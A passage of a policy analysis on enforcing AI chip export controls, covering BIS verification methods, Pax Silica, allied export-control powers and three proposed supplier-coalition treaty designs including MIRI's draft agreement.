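BIS would have to act on whatever the checks found. The administration has asked Congress to give the agency $450 million for the 2027 budget year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave it short of resources. BIS also uses outdated technology. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) refers to staff shortages and licensing delays in April, before the November rule added licence applications for five more countries and for data centres with Chinese customers.

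The delay method suits an agency in this position because chip makers would build and run most of the system. Even the highest estimate of its yearly running cost is less than 3 percent of BIS's requested budget.

Someone would still have to visit the sites where chips stop reporting. Suppliers now do much of this work, often leaving it to local salespeople who want the sale to go through, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

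Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, much as governments license accountants to check company books. The auditors would direct video walkthroughs, visit data centres and review how carefully exporters had checked their customers. They would upload their findings to a BIS database, and BIS's own officers would concentrate on high-risk cases. No such scheme exists yet.

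The scheme's success would depend on who chose and paid the auditors. An auditor hired by the exporter has a reason to find nothing wrong, and a smuggler with millions of dollars at stake can afford a bribe. BIS could reduce these risks by assigning auditors itself, repeating a random sample of their inspections, and withdrawing accreditation from any firm that missed obvious problems. BIS would still need staff for this, but far fewer than if it inspected every site itself.

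### What a host government has to allow

BIS officers need the host government's consent to inspect a data centre, but the other methods depend less on that government. A private auditor can enter with the owner's permission, and an exporter can make that permission a condition of sale. Random returns require secure storage and trained staff at an American embassy or consulate. They also require a registry to cover chips that have changed hands abroad, which BIS could complete only with help from resellers and foreign governments.

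Response-delay checks require the least cooperation from the host country. A server in Singapore can check chips in Johor without any extra equipment in Malaysia. Malaysia would only have to let the data centres exchange short messages with a foreign server, and those messages need not contain information about customers or their work. Some countries restrict what data may leave their territory, so Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would apply in those countries and to allow for different methods.

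A government that objected could forbid operators to run the software or admit the auditors. It might do so to protect its sovereignty or because China pressed it to. Thousands of chips would then stop responding, and BIS could not tell the smuggled ones from the rest. Huizenga's text lets Commerce set different requirements for different countries, so Commerce could demand site visits instead. If the government refused those as well, BIS could reject further licence applications, since the November rule already makes cooperation a factor for the five countries it singled out.

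The promise of easier licences may work better than the threat of refusal. Huizenga's text would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia says it would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval. Malaysia's government has its own reason to agree. It has asked Washington for a list of the companies importing chips, and the record Commerce could keep under the Act would include their names.

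A host government may also allow the checks and then ignore the results. Suppose that 1,000 chips in a Bangkok data centre stop responding to the checks and the Thai police decline to investigate. BIS could blacklist the operator and warn other sellers, but it could not search the building or question the staff, and the chips might already be running in China. Losing future supply would badly hurt a real cloud company but would matter little to a firm set up to make a single large purchase.

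## Coalitions of chip-supplying states: Pax Silica and three written designs

If chips go missing from a data centre in Thailand, foreign governments cannot make the Thai police search it, but the states that supply the chips can stop sending more. Watching a few supplier companies is also easier than watching every airport a smuggler might use, as transit states have to do. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use good under the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Most of the companies at those steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments acting together could cut off almost any buyer.

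Suppliers must decide whether to sell based on what the buyer tells them. Unlike a transit coalition, which fails where a state is missing, a supplier coalition fails where a buyer lies convincingly. The United States and Taiwan both support the controls, yet Company-1's servers allegedly left both countries with ordinary paperwork. Suppliers can still refuse the next order from a buyer who lied.

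### Pax Silica as it stands

The closest thing to a supplier coalition today is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Netherlands held back at first but now appears in Startmag's list of signatories. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but has not formally signed.

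The signatories promise closer economic ties and encourage joint work on chips, minerals, energy and logistics. On enforcement, they only recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies and infrastructure. They do not commit to refusing sales, inspecting shipments or seizing goods. The text, attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), does not mention export controls or China.

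The word "respective" lets each government keep its own rules. Singapore, whose ministers say they enforce only Singapore's laws, could sign without changing anything, and its statement after the summit called the declaration "non-binding" (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025)). States that endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative also accept no legal duty, but they at least make a political commitment to search and seize suspect cargo. When reporters asked Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, what signatories would have to do, he mentioned information sharing but gave few details, and he did not directly answer a question about curtailing exports to China, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*.

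Ten participants went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration defines "sensitive technologies" to include goods whose "illicit transfer" would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, which is close to Washington's argument for controlling AI chips. It defines "critical infrastructure" to include ports, terminals and logistics networks. Helberg wrote that "defining these foundations together lets us protect them together", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The participants also plan working groups, including one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs" that could take up suspicious cargo. But the declaration creates no duty to act, and neither Taiwan nor the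 Netherlands was among the ten.

Membership does not yet bring easier access to chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later BIS began to require licences for AI chips going there. BIS imposed the same requirement on Malaysia, which had not joined Pax Silica by July. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) reports that signatories do get "concierge" help buying American AI products, and it describes the initiative as an effort to build an economic order, not just to deny China technology. Pax Silica is therefore mainly a trade and investment club, so calling it a failed attempt at interdiction would be unfair.

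Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian signatories in July, which left out Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society, explains that the region sees Pax Silica as an American bid for influence against China. Most governments there prefer bilateral deals with Washington, which bring much of the same investment and market access without visible alignment. The Philippines also gained a 4,000-acre industrial zone. In Singapore, 66.3 percent of respondents to a 2026 survey said they would choose China over the United States if forced to pick one, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier. Singapore would find a duty to seize cargo bound for China much harder to accept than a non-binding declaration.

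### Which allies could refuse a sale by law

Supplier states also need laws that let them stop a sale. The older export-control groups do not provide the rules needed for AI chips. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can add to its list of dual-use goods only by unanimous agreement, usually once a year. Adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, and Russia, a member, can block it. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state.

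CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, finds that allies can generally use their own laws to control chips and chipmaking equipment that the older lists leave out, but that they have few of the U.S. government's other powers.

| Power | United States | EU states | Japan | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods outside the older lists | Yes | Yes, for public security or human rights | Yes | Yes |
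| Restrict sales to named foreign companies | Yes | Only through sanctions | Yes, if linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Yes, but more narrowly than the United States |
| Control unlisted goods by their use | Yes, including for making advanced chips | Weapons and military uses, possibly more | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Control foreign-made goods built with national technology | Yes | No | No | No |

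The Netherlands and Japan have already used the power in the first row. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for advanced chipmaking equipment under an EU provision that leaves such decisions to member states. Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. Taiwan, the most important supplier of the chips, plans to add AI chips to its own control list.

The missing power in the last row leaves a serious gap. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for sales of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the Japanese rule did not apply. A Taiwanese server builder with a factory in Malaysia could do the same if Taiwan controlled only what left its own ports. For now, the coalition depends on the American foreign direct product rule to cover this gap.

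CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement capacity, as well as weak laws, help explain why allies lag behind American policy. Japan and the Netherlands announced their equipment controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and most came from Japan and the Netherlands.

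### Compelling allies to match

Members of Congress want to compel slow allies to act. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills on their way into the defence bill, is meant to make allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Equipment matters because a chip wears out or becomes obsolete in a few years, while a machine can produce chips for much longer.

BIS has used compulsion before. In December 2024 it extended its controls to foreign-made equipment containing any American-origin integrated circuit, counting circuits made on American machines as American. CSIS notes that this definition covers practically every chip on earth. South Korean companies' sales of equipment and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea became subject to American restrictions, though the companies could be exempted if their government adopted equivalent controls.

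The objection to compulsion is that it weakens a voluntary coalition. A government that expects Washington to overrule it has less reason to offer help, and its companies have more reason to avoid American parts. An episode in June 2026 supports this concern. Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models without warning, then reversed the decision. Simanjuntak reports that India asked for a promise that it would not happen again, and that European leaders used the episode to argue for less dependence on American models.

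Supporters of compulsion can point to the stockpiling of 2023, which happened while Washington waited for allies to act. Washington can compel a Dutch or Korean company to refuse a sale because the company needs American technology, but it cannot use the same rule to make customs officers in Rotterdam or Busan inspect shipments more closely. Compulsion therefore works better for stopping equipment sales than for catching smuggled servers, which requires other governments to share information willingly.

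### Three designs with different aims

Researchers have written more ambitious designs for supplier coalitions. Each would use access to chips to make governments control dangerous AI projects, including their own. None is mainly meant to keep chips from China, as current American policy is.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it seeks to prevent | Catastrophes from advanced AI, and a future in which few countries share its benefits | Very large training runs without safety and security checks | The creation of superintelligence before anyone can make it safe |
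| Main obligation of members | Regulate AI at home and share its benefits | Meet an international agency's standards and track chips | Ban large training runs and let inspectors monitor AI chips |
| Likely founders | The United States and its democratic allies | The supplier states, all American allies | The United States and China |

#### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members of the proposed coalition would commit to regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in their own countries. They would also commit to sharing its benefits, especially with poorer members, and to stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

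Under the third commitment, the one that affects outsiders, members would coordinate export controls on AI chips, much as Western states did during the Cold War through a committee called COCOM. They could later extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models. Outsiders could develop, acquire or use such models only on terms members set together. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and would then lose access to the same hardware and software.

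O'Keefe relies on benefits to attract members, such as subsidised use of AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. Poorer states would help decide what they received. Offering benefits is the design's best idea, because it gives a government with no AI industry to regulate a reason to join. But a state could collect its share and leave, so O'Keefe wants benefits that a departing member could not easily keep. Access to a model running in another member's data centre would be better for this than a shipment of servers, because the host can end access at any time.

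The design also relies on governments to police themselves. An international organisation would write common standards and send experts to check compliance, and members would review one another. O'Keefe concedes that governments may go easy on national champions or on their own military projects. Funding is another problem, since arms-control bodies have often struggled to raise money.

#### The Secure Chips Agreement

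Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Members would withhold large quantities of the newest AI chips from any state that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safety and security standards. An excluded state could regain access by meeting those standards. The controls would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so ordinary electronics would not be affected.

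The agreement would develop out of the existing export controls in four phases:

1. Suppliers give each chip a unique identifier and record its owners in a registry.
2. Auditors check a random sample, and the last recorded holder answers for any missing chip.
3. Chipmakers add security features, possibly including location checks and a periodic permission without which the chip slows down or stops.
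4. Members withhold the newest chips from states outside the agency's system.

This order is sensible because suppliers can build the registry before persuading any importing country to accept inspections. Belfield suggests that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could start it. But that list omits server builders and resellers, which have been central to the known smuggling cases. A registry without Super Micro would have lost track of Company-1's servers at the most important moment.

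Belfield expects suppliers to have their own reasons not to supply outsiders. If they regulate AI at home, they will not want another country to attract developers by becoming an unregulated "compute haven". Outsiders also cannot rely on a stockpile for long, because competitors will soon have better chips.

The three main objections are that the agreement would reward smuggling, that it would divide the world into states that are allowed the best chips and states that are not, and that it could antagonise China. Belfield answered the first in 2024 by saying that smuggling was small and that the incentive to smuggle already existed. Smuggling is no longer small. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Experience has since supported the second objection. According to the Atlantic Council, the UAE, India and Singapore resented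 their second-tier status under the AI Diffusion Rule.

Belfield replied that the agreement would at least offer China a way back to chips that Washington otherwise denied it. Washington has since allowed some H200 sales to China without asking it to accept any AI safety standard, so Beijing now has less reason to accept inspections in return for chips.

#### The MIRI draft

The third design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs above 10²² operations.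 Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers, would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor.

Article I reserves AI chips that could lead to superintelligence for members, and Article VI turns this into trade rules.

| Item | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approval, with tracking | Presumed denial |
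| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the United States and China must both agree | Presumed denial |
| Other advanced chips, made on a 28-nanometre process or finer | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |
| Remote access to AI chips in member states | Under monitoring | Under the same monitoring, though members could ban it |

The last two rows show how different the draft is from current policy. Outsiders would need permission to buy many ordinary chips, including those in smartphones, so staying out would affect much more than AI companies. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states if inspectors could check what they were doing, which would give them a lawful alternative to smuggling.

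BIS now regulates rental by the number of chips, whereas the draft regulates it by what the customer computes. A Chinese company can rent 757 H100s from a foreign operator without crossing BIS's threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 757 would need about 15 days at the same efficiency. A rental below BIS's threshold could therefore complete a training run that the draft bans.

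Members would have to give 14 days' notice of every chip transfer, and inspectors could watch the transfer and monitor the chips continuously after delivery. Such a system would have made it much harder for Company-1 to show dummy servers to visiting auditors, as it allegedly did, but would cost far more than the checks Congress is considering.

Article XII applies to any state, member or not, that tries to build superintelligence. Members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Members agree not to treat proportionate action by one another as aggression, but a non-member has not agreed to this and could treat an attack on its territory as an act of war. The threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear-armed one would be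 very dangerous.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the severe restrictions of the final stage. A reader who thinks the chance is much smaller will find those restrictions too severe, whatever the details of the trade rules.

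Taiwan presents a practical problem for any such treaty, since few states recognise it and China claims it. Under the proposal, Taiwan could accept chip inspections in the same way it accepts international nuclear inspections. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows those inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

### What would bring Malaysia in

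Malaysia is a good test for these designs because it has large data centres and a busy airport, and does not want to choose between the United States and China. All three designs would offer it dependable access to chips in return for accepting rules and inspections. Its government would have strong reasons to accept, because its data centres attract so much investment. The obligations would differ greatly between the designs. The MIRI draft, for example, would require Malaysia's data centres to admit inspectors permanently and turn away customers who wanted to train large models.

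A transit country without data centres would be harder to win over. Refusing it chips would do it little harm, and cargo planes bound for other countries could still land there. A supplier coalition can decide who may buy a chip but has little control over the route a dishonest buyer uses to ship it onward. The benefits O'Keefe describes would help, since a country with a cargo airport and no AI industry might inspect crates in return for cheap use of AI models or money for its customs service.

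Access also has to be more dependable than what a country can get from a bilateral deal with Washington. O'Keefe suggests procedures that would restrain powerful members from acting unilaterally. After the June episode with Anthropic's models, the coalition seems to need such procedures to succeed, because membership is worth little more than a bilateral promise if Washington can cut off a member without warning.

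The United States could try a modest version without a treaty. It already presumes approval for most chip licences to the UAE, and it could do the same for countries that inspect suspicious cargo, share import records and allow location checks. Officials would still have to examine each buyer, since Megaspeed built its business in Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

Such a coalition could start with the five main supplier states and gradually increase the penalties for states that stay out, from slower licences to smaller quotas and finally refusal. A small group can agree faster than Wassenaar's members, and gradual penalties give governments time to change course before they lose an industry. But buyers also have time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did in 2023. Suppliers could reduce stockpiling by limiting quantities at the first step, before they announce any ban.

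### If China stays outside

A coalition can't treat China as just another non-member, because China makes its own chips and can punish countries that join. According to CSIS, China has passed at least five laws since 2020 that strengthen its powers of economic coercion, and it can now apply export controls to particular countries and to goods abroad. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that "China won't just swallow this" as the Dutch moved closer to American controls. A supplier coalition would have to protect its members against such retaliation, but none of the three designs includes a detailed plan for this.

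China cannot yet offer outsiders a replacement for the coalition's chips, because Huawei makes too few even for Chinese customers. If Chinese production grew quickly, states that disliked the coalition's rules could buy from China instead. O'Keefe says that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined, and he leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. Belfield expects the International AI Agency to begin without China. The Secure Chips Agreement depends on the supplier states keeping their lead.

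Both designs could still limit how much computing power China obtains. They could not ensure that nobody trains a dangerous model, because Chinese companies already have enough chips to train one. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a training run using a twentieth of those chips would exceed their 10²⁴ limit in under three hours.

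Better algorithms would widen the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a limit that seemed safe when members signed would soon be too high. This is why their draft restricts research as well as chips and makes China a founder with a veto over the agreement's decisions. They think an American pause without China would gain only about six months.
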